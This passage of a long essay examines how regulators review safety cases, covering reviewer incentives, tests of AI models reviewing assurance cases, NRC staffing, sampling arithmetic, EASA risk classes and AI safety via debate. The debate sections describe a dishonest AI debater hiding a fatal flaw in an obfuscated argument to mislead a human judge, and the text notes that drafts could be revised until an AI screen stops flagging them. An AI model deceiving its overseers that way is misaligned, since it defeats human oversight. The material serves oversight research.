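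When a reviewer catches a serious mistake, everybody can see the work this creates, but a missed mistake may leave no trace. Naito cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without real control over it. Such a person has a reason to want the system fixed, but their job may only allow them to sign.

We lack direct measurements of how incentives affect safety reviewers, but motivation does affect performance in laboratory search tasks. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewarding people for finding a rare target reduced the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the effect was also smaller among people who were more interested in the task and among people given false feedback on their performance. Still, *Reducing the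 low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that many attempts to reduce the effect have had little success.

Incentives can also push reviewers to object too much. An official whom newspapers will blame for an accident, but nobody will blame for a delay, has good reason to ask for one more analysis. The Hazards Forum participants described something like this when they complained that requirements are added but never removed. Reviewers are probably most likely to keep quiet about problems when they work for the company or depend on it for their next contract, as independent advisers often do.

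### A reviewer with weeks, colleagues and legal powers

The doctors in Pakistan had about 12 minutes for each case and could not order another test. A nuclear regulator can spend years on an application, send questions, and refuse a licence. The percentages from these experiments therefore do not apply to safety review, and some of a regulator's protections are strong.

Independent work is probably the most valuable safeguard. When NRC staff ran their own calculations on NuScale's design, the outcome did not depend on how persuasive NuScale's text was. Civil Aviation Authority assessors do no such checks, so they are more vulnerable to a document that is convincing but wrong.

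Having more than one reviewer should also help. If one reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors and a second independently misses 30 per cent, both will miss only 9 per cent. The mammogram study gives this some support, since at least one radiologist in the later session found each of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and all six found seven of them. But two people who read the same misleading citation are likely to make the same mistake. The second may also check less carefully after learning that the first has approved the document. A signature from somebody who has not read the document, like QinetiQ's, adds no further check.

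Extra time helps only if reviewers have a reason to use it, and they are unlikely to spend a week investigating a paragraph that seems fine. The laboratory experiments on citations and long explanations are about what makes a paragraph seem fine, so the effects they found probably occur in safety review too, though perhaps not at the same size.

The low-prevalence effect may carry over less well. Caruso and colleagues found that it was considerably stronger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, because repeatedly hearing that there had been nothing to find made them expect nothing. Safety reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* compared medical professionals with novices and found a smaller effect among the professionals, and little or no effect in either group without feedback. Long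 safety documents also commonly contain small errors, which gives reviewers some practice in objecting, though not necessarily to the errors that matter.

The experiments make reviewing look easier than it is in one respect. The cancer was in the picture and the wrong diagnosis was on the screen, so a participant who looked hard enough could find the problem. No participant had to notice a hazard that was missing from the material, such as a robot with a flat battery in front of the fire exit.

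## Can AI systems do the reviewing?

A regulator can run fifty copies of an AI reviewer almost as easily as one, so in principle the effort of reviewing could fall as fast as the effort of writing. Boredom also doesn't affect how software reviews a long document. But researchers have only begun to test whether it can find what is wrong with a safety case.

### How a model reviews a safety case

In November 2025, Yu and colleagues published the most detailed test so far. They first turned each GSN diagram into structured text. The text gives every element a label, such as G3 for a claim or Sn6 for a piece of evidence, and records which element supports which.

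They then turned Kelly's four review stages, from understanding the argument to criticising it, into instructions. At the stage that concerns structure, for example, the model looks for circular arguments and for claims with nothing beneath them. It does one stage at a time and reports each fault in a fixed form. For the warehouse robot, a good answer would look like this:

- Issue (G1, "The robot will stop before it hits a person")
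- Description (1, G1, all 200 trials took place on dry concrete)
- Suggestion (1, G1, repeat the trials on a wet floor)

The model also scores the whole argument from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The rules make the answers easy to compare and stop the model from giving general advice. They contain no engineering knowledge, so the point about wet floors has to come from the model.

### 960 reviews

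Yu and colleagues tried this with four models on four small published assurance cases, including one for a pump that gives patients painkillers and one for the Baidu Apollo component described earlier. None of the cases had more than 76 elements. Each model received either a plain instruction, the step-by-step rules, or the rules plus a worked example. With four review stages and five repeats, this made 960 reviews.

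One of the researchers then scored every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was. These are the averages, with 1 as the best score and 5 as the worst:

| Model | Plain instruction | Step-by-step rules | Rules and a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

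The rules clearly helped, but the averages hide a gap between how informative and how useful the reviews were. Given a worked example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.1 for informativeness but only 3 for usefulness when it criticised the arguments. Its most useful reviews were about the structure of the diagram, which is easier to review.

Two claims in the pump's safety case accidentally had the same label, G3. The claim about giving too much of the drug had no evidence beneath it, but the claim about giving too little did. DeepSeek-R1 correctly objected to the first, while Gemini objected to both. In another review, GPT-4.1 found all five duplicated labels in the document, though the models often missed some. They also criticised documents that the safety cases cited but the researchers had not supplied, whereas a human reviewer would have asked for the files.

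More worryingly, all four models sometimes missed claims that the writers had marked as undeveloped. The Nimrod reviewers made a similar mistake with the unfinished entry for H73.

The models' own marks for the safety cases were not much use. Their averages were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models disagreed about individual cases. Yu and colleagues measured how far they agreed with a statistic that equals 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The statistic was below zero in nine of twelve comparisons.

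A more basic limit of the study is that nobody had a list of the real faults in these documents, so we can't tell from the scores what share of them the models found. For a better test, a researcher could, for example, give a model NuScale's first application as filed and count how many of the NRC's 29 tracked issues it raised. Current models' training data may include the outcome, so a regulator would do better to use a case it has never published.

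All four models are also old. In Idaho, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a much better plant description than GPT-4o. Newer models would probably review better too, but nobody appears to have repeated the review experiment with them.

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared the structure of assurance cases written by GPT-4o with that of human versions. In two collections, the AI's cases contained matches for 75 and 99 per cent of the human elements. The links between elements matched much less well, scoring 0.50 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Part of that difference may come from the method, because the original AI-written cases had no recorded links and the researchers had GPT-4o add them afterwards. Still, a reviewer who finds all the expected headings in an AI-written case should check what each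 piece of evidence is attached to.

Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained a program to predict which elements should be linked. Given one real link and one false one, it ranked the real one higher about 76 per cent of the time. The program is accurate enough to suggest where a reviewer might look, but far too unreliable to approve anything.

### Models that raise objections

Other researchers ask a model only for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. The Large Hadron Collider test that Graydon and Lehman criticised is an early example. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Lutz and their co-workers told GPT-3.5 to act as an expert safety analyst and gave it one claim at a time, with no other information about the system. The model fully matched more than half of the human objections, partly matched over a third and missed fewer than 15 per cent.

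The missed objections tended to question assumptions built into the claims. For example, one claim relied on a protection system detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal, and a human analyst had asked whether the system could mistake another signal of similar frequency for it. The model's review treated 10 MHz as the right thing to watch.

The same model was good at raising possibilities from outside the document. The researchers kept asking it for more objections about a small drone's battery and got five new ones that they considered reasonable. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging repeated interference, such as bird attacks, which apparently happen quite often. An AI reviewer might likewise raise the question of where the warehouse robot stops when its battery runs flat. This would help with the hardest part of reviewing, finding hazards that the document omits.

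But the model also suggested redundant and far-fetched objections, including budget constraints. Somebody has to separate the useful objections from the rest, and there is some evidence that experts find this difficult.

The evidence starts with a 2024 study by Viger and colleagues, in which two safety experts rated 171 AI-generated defeaters for the collider's protection system and a car's adaptive cruise control. They gave each defeater three marks, for what was wrong, where it was in the argument, and why it mattered. A mark of 0 meant absent or unacceptable, 1 meant generic, and 2 meant specific and reasonable. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, then calculated how well the experts agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

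κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, the experts gave the same mark to 42 out of 75, or 56 per cent. One expert had given 0, 1 and 2 to 1, 19 and 55 defeaters, and the other to 1, 24 and 50. If they had handed out marks at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on

(1 × 1 + 19 × 24 + 55 × 50) ÷ 75² ≈ 57 per cent,

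so kappa is about −0.02, slightly worse than chance. Across both systems and all three kinds of mark, kappa ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. The paper's abstract gives it as below 0.442, but that is the highest of the six values.

These numbers overstate the experts' disagreement. Both experts gave most defeaters the top mark for their reasons, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa. They were also rating how specific each part was, and each gave a zero to only one of the 75 reasons. The result shows that two experts can disagree about whether an objection is generic, but not that they would disagree about whether a wet floor matters.

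Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to do the marking, using the defeaters the experts had agreed on. It performed fairly well, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1, and such software can at least apply the same standard every day. But regulators most need help with the defeaters that experts dispute, and for those the classifier has no agreed answer to learn from.

A long list of weak objections takes a lot of time to review, as curl's volunteers discovered. If each of those 171 defeaters took 20 minutes to settle, a reviewer would need 57 hours, and a model could produce another 171 overnight. If only five revealed a real problem, the reviewer would spend most of those hours dismissing the others, which makes people more likely to miss the few that matter. The applicant could also use AI to answer each objection at length, and the reviewer would then have to read the answers.

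Reviewers could record why they kept or dismissed each objection so that a second reviewer wouldn't repeat their work, though writing the record also takes time. A simpler precaution is to ask the model for its ten strongest objections, which only works if the model can rank them.

### Screening before a full check

Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, calculated how much a low-effort ranking can help when full checks are scarce. Suppose a safety case has 400 items of evidence, and eight of them (2 per cent) have a problem that a full check would reveal. A reviewer has time to check 20 items fully. If the reviewer picks those 20 at random, an average of 0.4 will have a problem.

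Now a model scores all 400 items, and the reviewer checks the 20 most suspicious. The benefit depends on how much information, measured in bits, the score gives about whether an item is worth checking. A useless score gives 0 bits per item, while a perfect one would give about 0.14 here, because most items are fine and there is little uncertainty to remove. Suppose the model's score gives 0.01 bits per item.

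You proved that the share of checks that find something cannot exceed

p + √((ln 2 ÷ 2) × J × K ÷ B),

where p is the share of items worth checking, J is the information in the score, K is the number of items screened and B is the number of full checks. With these numbers,

0.02 + √(0.347 × 0.01 × 400 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.283.

Even a weak screen could raise the share of checks that find something from 2 per cent to at most about 28 per cent, or between five and six in every 20.

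The true limit in this example is lower, because You's formula has to hold for every possible case and is generous when problems are rare. Suppose a share q of the 20 chosen items has a problem, and a share r of the other 380. Then knowing which items the screen chose provides

0.05 × D(q) + 0.95 × D(r) bits per item,

where D(x) = x log₂(x ÷ 0.02) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x) ÷ 0.98). That total cannot be more than the 0.01 bits in the score, which limits q to about 12 per cent. The reviewer would find two or three problems instead of 0.4, about six times as many, for the same effort. Five or six of the eight would still be in the unread pile.

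Lei You also showed that screening a larger pool helps most when the screen occasionally gives a very strong signal. A number that differs from the one in its source document is that kind of signal. Vague impressions that a paragraph is thin are weaker signals, and collecting more of them soon stops helping.

The model has two limits that matter for safety cases. It ranks existing items, so a hazard nobody wrote down never gets a score. It also assumes nobody is writing to fool the screen, though Lei You acknowledges that an adversary could give bad material the features the screen selects for.

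An honest applicant could do the same by accident. The Department of Energy plans to have a reviewing agent check AI-written documents against NRC guidance before submission, which should remove many careless mistakes. But if the applicant revises a draft until the agent stops flagging problems, and the NRC then screens it with similar software, the second screen will find little because the remaining faults will be ones that neither program can detect.

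### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC has strong reasons to want AI reviewers, because it has been losing staff while preparing for more work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) that the commission had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements.

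Commissioner Bradley Crowell had given senators similar figures in May. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) quotes him as saying that 510 employees had left in 16 months, including many senior executives and subject experts, and only 59 had joined. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, puts the workforce at roughly 2,800 full-time equivalents at the start of 2025, so the net loss was about 16 per cent.

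Congress tried to help in 2024 by letting the NRC hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had given $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people and had not used the other two powers. Officials told GAO that they first had to finish a reorganisation and a workforce planning tool, which they had delayed several times. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) notes that the agency expects more applications for advanced reactors and has struggled to hire and keep the staff to license them.

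The deadlines have become shorter too. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which, according to the NRC, directs it to set fixed limits of no more than 12 or 18 months for its evaluations. Recent reviews have already been finishing early, as the NRC's figures show:

| Review | Planned months | Actual months | Resources below estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 test reactor | 21 | 18 | 6% |
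| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 | 10 | 43% |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 | 13% |
| Columbia-class submarine propulsion plant | 14 | 10 | 29% |
| NuScale's second design | 24 | 22 | 8% |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 | 18 | 11% |

TerraPower's review took a third less time than planned but used only 11 per cent fewer resources. The agency therefore seems to have fitted most of the planned work into fewer months. That requires more effort per month, which is hard to keep up with a shrinking staff. The Hermes 2 review saved much more work, probably because the reviewers had already reviewed the same company's Hermes 1.

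In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, gave AI some of the credit for faster reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). That may be true of recent work, but AI cannot explain all the results in the table, because the NRC delivered its first internal AI tool, SimplifAI, in 2025, and Hermes 1 had its construction permit by the end of 2023. Nobody appears to have published figures that separate the effect of AI from that of deadlines, familiar designs and better applications.

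The agency's plans for 2026 included piloting AI agents and using AI in acceptance reviews, the early check that an application is complete enough to examine. Acceptance reviews seem a sensible place to start, because a missing chapter is easy to confirm and the full review comes afterwards. In September, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the agency was rewriting its AI strategy and would release the new version in the coming months.

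Much less is known about the quality of the faster reviews. The NRC (2026) describes itself as "built for speed without sacrificing safety". The NRC Office of the Inspector General lists reforming regulation "while Ensuring Regulatory Integrity" first among the agency's challenges. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that senators at the May hearing raised concerns about the risks of fast-tracking. None of this shows whether reviewers now find more or fewer of the faults in an application. A fall in the number of formal questions could mean that applications had improved, or that the people who used to ask the difficult questions had retired.

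Argonne National Laboratory has a more ambitious proposal to automate much of the exchange between applicant and regulator. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, describes two routes, a "lightweight exchange" and the formal request for additional information that the NRC uses now. Dave projects that reviews would take up to 77 per cent less labour and 65 per cent less time, which would cut an 18-month review to about six months. Dave also suggests that applying the same approach to all federal paperwork could save nearly 1 per cent of American GDP. These are projections, and the GDP estimate assumes that reactor safety questions have much in common with other federal paperwork, such as tax forms.

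A lightweight route makes sense for a question about a missing unit or an out-of-date reference, but it can be hard to tell which questions are minor. NuScale's boron problem could have first appeared as a small query about a concentration in one part of the plant. If two programs handle such queries without human involvement, no engineer at the NRC gets the chance to notice that an answer is odd.

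### Shared mistakes, long answers and responsibility

If a model leaves the reactor protection system out of a draft, a second copy of the same model may miss the omission. Suppose a draft has ten serious errors and the reviewing model catches 70 per cent of those it is able to recognise. If it can recognise all ten, an average of three remain. If it shares a blind spot with the writing model that covers four of them, an average of 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.8 remain. The human who reads the draft next will also see a report that an independent check has taken place.

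Using another company's model as the reviewer has limited benefit. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The models in Yu and colleagues' study did disagree with one another, but about as often as they would by chance, which suggests noisy marking more than a useful variety of opinions.

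Letting the reviewing model open the evidence is a better remedy, because the contents of a test report don't depend on what the model tends to overlook. Any program that can open the design document and compare two numbers will catch an error like Idaho's wrong leak-rate limit, whichever model wrote the draft. It could also count the robot's braking trials and check which software version they used. It might still miss a safety limit presented as an operating range, since the number would match the source.

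AI judges can also mistake length for quality. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded them by repeating the list items in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4. Better models evidently resist crude padding, but the experiment didn't test the more plausible padding in a 500-page safety case. If a regulator's software gave longer documents better marks, applicants would soon learn to write longer documents, which human reviewers would then have to read.

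Before adopting a tool, a regulator can easily test whether padding affects its marks by adding 50 pages of repetition to an old safety case and seeing whether the mark changes. It can also avoid overall marks and ask the tool narrower questions, such as whether the cited report describes the current version of the robot.

Responsibility is harder to build into an AI reviewer, because a model can explain its conclusions but nobody can hold it to account for them. An NRC reviewer can explain to the advisory committee why a calculation convinced them, and can lose their job for not having read it. Supporters of AI review can fairly reply that officials already sign for work they haven't done themselves. British defence officials sign a summary of evidence held in several places, and engineers rely on simulation software whose calculations they could not reproduce by hand. But engineers compare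 simulations with measurements before trusting them. AI reviewers of safety cases have no comparable record, so an official who relies on such a reviewer cannot yet say how often it misses a serious fault.

The best argument for AI reviewers is that human review is often poor. Nobody at QinetiQ read the Nimrod reports. Expert referees missed invented references in at least 50 conference papers, and a program that looked up every reference would probably have caught most of them. A regulator with six days for a 25-day job might do much better if software checked the cross-references and arithmetic.

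That depends on how reviewers use the time saved. If they run their own calculations or visit the site, they may find hazards that both the applicant and the software missed. At the NRC, though, deadlines are getting shorter and the staff is shrinking, so reviewers may not have any extra time for this work.

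## Can reviewers check a sample instead of the whole document?

Regulators already check only part of what they receive. The Civil Aviation Authority reviews the riskier changes and lets the others go ahead, and ONR's inspectors study some parts of a reactor's safety case closely and others hardly at all. How much they learn about the parts they skip depends mainly on how common the faults are.

### The arithmetic of random checks

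Suppose a safety case cites 400 items of evidence, of which eight are unsound. A reviewer opens 40 items at random and recognises any unsound one. The first unsound item escapes with probability 360/400, because 360 of the 400 places are outside the sample. If it escapes, the second has 359 of the remaining 399 places to hide in, and so on:

P(all eight escape) = 360/400 × 359/399 × … × 353/393 ≈ 0.43

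The reviewer therefore finds at least one unsound item about 57 per cent of the time. The result changes a great deal with the number of unsound items:

| Unsound items among 400 | Chance that 40 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 380 |
| 8 | 57% | 124 |
| 20 | 88% | 55 |
| 40 | 99% | 28 |

A random check of forty items is very likely to find a problem if a tenth of the evidence is unsound, but if only one item is unsound, the reviewer has to check nearly all of the items to be 95 per cent sure of finding it.

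A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 27 of the 400 items were unsound, 40 random checks would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time, so by the usual standard a clean sample cannot rule out that many unsound items. If reviewers also miss 30 per cent of the unsound items they check, as the radiologists missed 30 per cent of cancers in the clinic, the chances of finding an unsound item fall from 57 to 44 per cent and from 10 to 7 per cent.

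Padding makes unsound items harder to find by sampling. Suppose the applicant adds another 400 items, all sound but unnecessary. The chance that 40 checks find a particular unsound item halves, from 10 per cent to 5, and the chance of finding at least one of eight falls from 57 per cent to 34. The applicant has not hidden anything or written anything false. The regulator can restore the 10 per cent chance by doubling its checks to 80, or it can limit the length of submissions.

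### Why auditors can rely on samples

Financial auditors check samples all the time, and for many of their questions it works well. Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices. An auditor checks 200 at random and finds that the company overstated them by £3 on average, with a standard deviation of £10. The best estimate of the total error is £30,000, and the usual 95 per cent range runs from about £16,000 to £44,000. If only an error above £100,000 would mislead investors, the auditor can accept the total without seeing the other 9,800 invoices. (Real errors are lumpier than this, so auditors often check the largest invoices individually.)

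The auditor is estimating a total, and a small error in the total does no harm. Invoices also resemble one another, so 200 of them are a fair guide to the rest.

A safety case can fail even if 392 of its 400 items are sound. If the warehouse robot's braking report concerns the wrong software, no number of good battery tests will make up for it. The items, such as braking trials, fire calculations and training records, also differ from one another more than invoices do, so a reviewer who finds a training record in order learns almost nothing about a fire calculation.

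Errors in safety evidence often share a cause, which can help or hurt the reviewer. Suppose 20 laboratories each supplied 20 of the 400 items, and faulty equipment at one laboratory made all 20 of its results wrong. Forty random checks across the whole pool will find at least one of the wrong results 88 per cent of the time. But a reviewer might save effort by using the 40 checks on everything from two laboratories, which will find the faulty laboratory only 10 per cent of the time.

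Reviewers who check only a sample of the evidence can't find a hazard that the writers left out, because the sample comes from what the writers included. Auditors have a similar problem with debts that a company has left off its books. One way to look for these debts is to start outside the books, with payments made after the end of the year, and check whether each one settled a debt that the accounts should have included. A safety reviewer can likewise walk round the warehouse first and then check whether the safety case includes each danger they saw.

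### How ONR chooses what to read

ONR's inspectors use judgement to choose their samples. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) advises them to look broadly at the highest-level claims and arguments first, then spend most of their effort on the parts that matter most for safety, are new, or are highly uncertain. It also advises them to take a few samples from less significant areas.

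Dallas particularly recommends the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks a narrow subject and examines it in full depth. For the robot, an inspector might take the claim that it stops for people, read the report on the braking trials, open the raw log, check which software version the robot was running, and then go to the warehouse to see whether the robot there runs the same one. An inspector who is short of time should take fewer samples but still examine each in full depth.

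Dallas considers three or four samples enough for most inspections, which is reasonable for finding bad habits. If a company keeps poor records in half of its departments, checking four departments at random will find the problem about 94 per cent of the time. If only a tenth of the departments have the problem, the figure is 34 per cent. Good judgement about where to look should raise both figures, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

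ONR also has a method for finding omissions, which Dallas warns "often represent the most serious of shortcomings". Before reading much of the document, the inspector writes down what it ought to cover, then compares that list with what the company submitted. This is much like listing the robot's hazards before opening its safety case. It takes little time, but it is limited by what the inspector knows.

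*Risk-informed and targeted engagements (RITE)* (2024), the regulator ONR's policy for its inspectors, acknowledges that sampling can leave shortfalls undiscovered. Inspectors must record why they chose each sample. If the reason is sound and the company is complying well, they need not keep searching just in case, because the law makes the company responsible for safety. This division of labour is sensible as long as someone at the company has understood the whole document. If a language model wrote most of it and the company's engineers also read only a sample, there may be parts that no one has checked.

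### EASA's risk classes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a more formal system. Under the rules and guidance in EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, a company seeking approval for an aircraft design divides its evidence into groups and proposes how closely the agency should check each one. EASA then makes its own decision, considering how likely the group is to contain an unnoticed mistake and how much harm the mistake could do.

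The likelihood depends on whether the work is novel, whether it is complex, and how well the company's design organisation has performed before. For evidence where a mistake could be critical to safety, the classes are:

| EASA's rating of the company | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| Medium | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
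| Low or unknown | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 4 |

Evidence that is not critical goes one class lower, unless it is already in Class 1. EASA does not verify Class 1 evidence. It typically reviews a small part of the data in Class 2 and a large amount in Class 3, where it also attends some tests. In Class 4 it attends many tests and interprets the results in detail. For flight tests of an aircraft's handling, the agency's own crew flies a small number of the planned test points in Class 2 and a large number in Class 4, according to a certification memorandum from EASA (2024).

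The system is riskiest in the top left corner of the table, where EASA can leave a highly rated company's critical evidence unchecked if the work is familiar and simple. This makes sense for a part that has flown safely for years, but it depends on the company describing the work accurately. EASA's guidance lists new functions as an example of novelty, so a complete description of MCAS would probably have put it in a higher class. But Boeing split the description across several documents, and a system that classifies evidence group by group could rate each piece as minor.

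EASA has some protection against this. It can look at any of the company's data, whatever the class, and it separately samples files from approved design organisations to check whether those organisations still deserve its trust. The company must report difficulties that arise during certification, and EASA revisits its decision when it learns something that changes the risk. Poor performance counts against a company on its next project, where a fall from a high to a medium rating moves every group of critical evidence up a class.

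### Why the author should not know what the reviewer will open

If a company knows which 40 of its 400 items the reviewer will check, it can put its best engineers on those 40 and leave the rest to a language model that nobody supervises. The reviewer will find no errors in the sample and learn nothing about the other 360 items.

Neglect becomes riskier if the reviewer draws the 40 items at random after the company has submitted the final version. If the company neglects 20 items and gets them wrong, the reviewer has an 88 per cent chance of opening at least one of them. A surprise draw is much less of a deterrent to a company with a single fault to hide, because the reviewer would miss it nine times out of ten.

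Companies can partly predict what either regulator will check. EASA tells the company how closely it will check each group of evidence, and ONR wants its inspectors to explain the scope of their plans to the companies they regulate. This openness helps companies prepare and may encourage them to take more care over the subjects that regulators consider dangerous. But it does harm if a company can be sure that nobody will open a particular file.

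A regulator could publish its criteria but keep the choice of files to itself. Dallas recommends something similar for inspections. The inspector should normally pick the samples, and if there is an overriding reason for the company to pick them, the inspector must make sure it cannot choose favourable ones. A few of the checks should also be random, to test how well the reviewer picks out risky items. Suppose a reviewer picks 30 items that seem risky, perhaps using an AI model's ranking, and another 10 at random. If both groups contain faults at about the same rate over several reviews, the method for picking risky items isn't working.

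### Arguments that need only one check

Finding a single flaw by random checking takes 380 checks because the reviewer doesn't know where it is. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a second AI to point to the flaw. Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, each trying to persuade a human judge. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say people will have to test in each setting.

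Their clearest example is about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the AIs, claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are actually 78,498. She must also state how many are in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to her total. The true numbers are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Bob, the other AI, picks a half where she is wrong, and she has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number, so the judge can catch an error in a count covering a million numbers by checking Alice's addition and testing whether that one number is prime.

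Debate could work on a safety case in a similar way. Bob objects that all the braking trials took place on a dry floor, Alice replies that some were on a wet one, and the judge checks the trial log. Bob can also raise the blocked fire exit, which no sample of the document's evidence could reveal. But Irving and colleagues note that debating a coin toss is pointless if nobody reveals the coin, and the judge here likewise needs a log and a floor plan that neither side could have altered.

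"AI safety via debate" includes one small experiment, in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two AIs competed to convince it. This result is encouraging, but a pixel needs far less interpretation than an engineering report.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge of an ideal debate has to read. Alice writes down every step of a calculation, Bob names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the calculation has s steps, the judge reads at most

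log₂(s) + 3 bits.

The logarithm is the number of bits in Bob's message naming the step, and the other three bits are the step's two inputs and its result. For a million steps, the total is about 23 bits. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each step combines two bits. Deciding whether 200 trials on dry concrete support a claim about a warehouse takes much more judgement than checking such a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list tests with real language models as future work.

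### When nobody can find the flaw

An opponent in a debate can point to a flaw only if they know where it is. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano found that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who was sure the conclusion was wrong. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

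They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is much harder. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements must be false, but cannot tell which without factoring the number. Splitting the ranges again doesn't help.

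The judge hears one side insist that the argument contains an error, yet nearly every step the judge checks is correct. The judge sees the same thing when a dishonest critic attacks an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to distrust this particular trick, because factoring a number is so much harder than testing whether it is prime. They found no similar clue in the physics debates.

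They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would be likely to expose a flaw in it. The argument has to be either short or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. If a single flaw can invalidate a 400-step argument, the judge again needs 380 checks.

The researchers had more success in dealing with vagueness. A dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. To prevent this, they saved a copy of the AI at the moment it made the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which had no information about which part of the argument was in dispute. A safety reviewer could try something similar by questioning two engineers separately about a test before either knows why it matters.

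An honest author can produce an obfuscated safety case. A company might ask a language model to justify a decision the company has already made, and the model might produce hundreds of plausible steps. An experienced engineer could be fairly sure the conclusion is wrong, because similar machines have hurt people, and still be unable to find the faulty step.

Safety regulators have an advantage over the judge of a debate because they don't need to find the flaw. The company has to show that its system is safe, and Dallas tells inspectors not to be too reluctant to reject a submission that fails to do so. But a rejection needs reasons that the company can act on, and "there must be a mistake somewhere" gives it little to act on.

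### Putting probabilities on the parts

More recent work has tried to remove the need for Bob to find the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest AI could win with a feasible amount of computing, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in detail. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version in which the debaters can still concentrate on a small part of the argument.

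Alice, now called the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one where Bob's probability seems wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. At the last step, a human judges the remaining claim. Alice gains points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and more points for larger errors.

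Suppose Alice offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice does the same thing one level down, his estimate is off by about one point, so she gains very little from her misleading argument.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The most important for safety cases is stability, meaning that small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, if the probability that each smaller claim is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ should be small.

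- Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4.
- Suppose the robot has a laser scanner and a pressure-sensitive bumper, and either one is enough to prevent an injury. The conclusion is wrong only if both claims are wrong, so ρ is 1, even if the two devices can fail for the same reason.
- Suppose a safety case needs all 400 of its items to be right. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 40 per cent, so ρ is 400.

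In training, Alice and Bob would need roughly ρ^d debates before the results began to favour honesty, where d is the number of levels in the argument. If Bob picked one of q smaller claims at random each time, they would need roughly q^d. With five claims at each of four levels, random choice takes about 625 debates, while the new protocol takes about 16 if ρ is 2. But if all five claims have to be true at every level, ρ is 5 and the new protocol has no advantage. The protocol therefore helps most with systems that have independent layers of protection, which regulators already prefer for other reasons.

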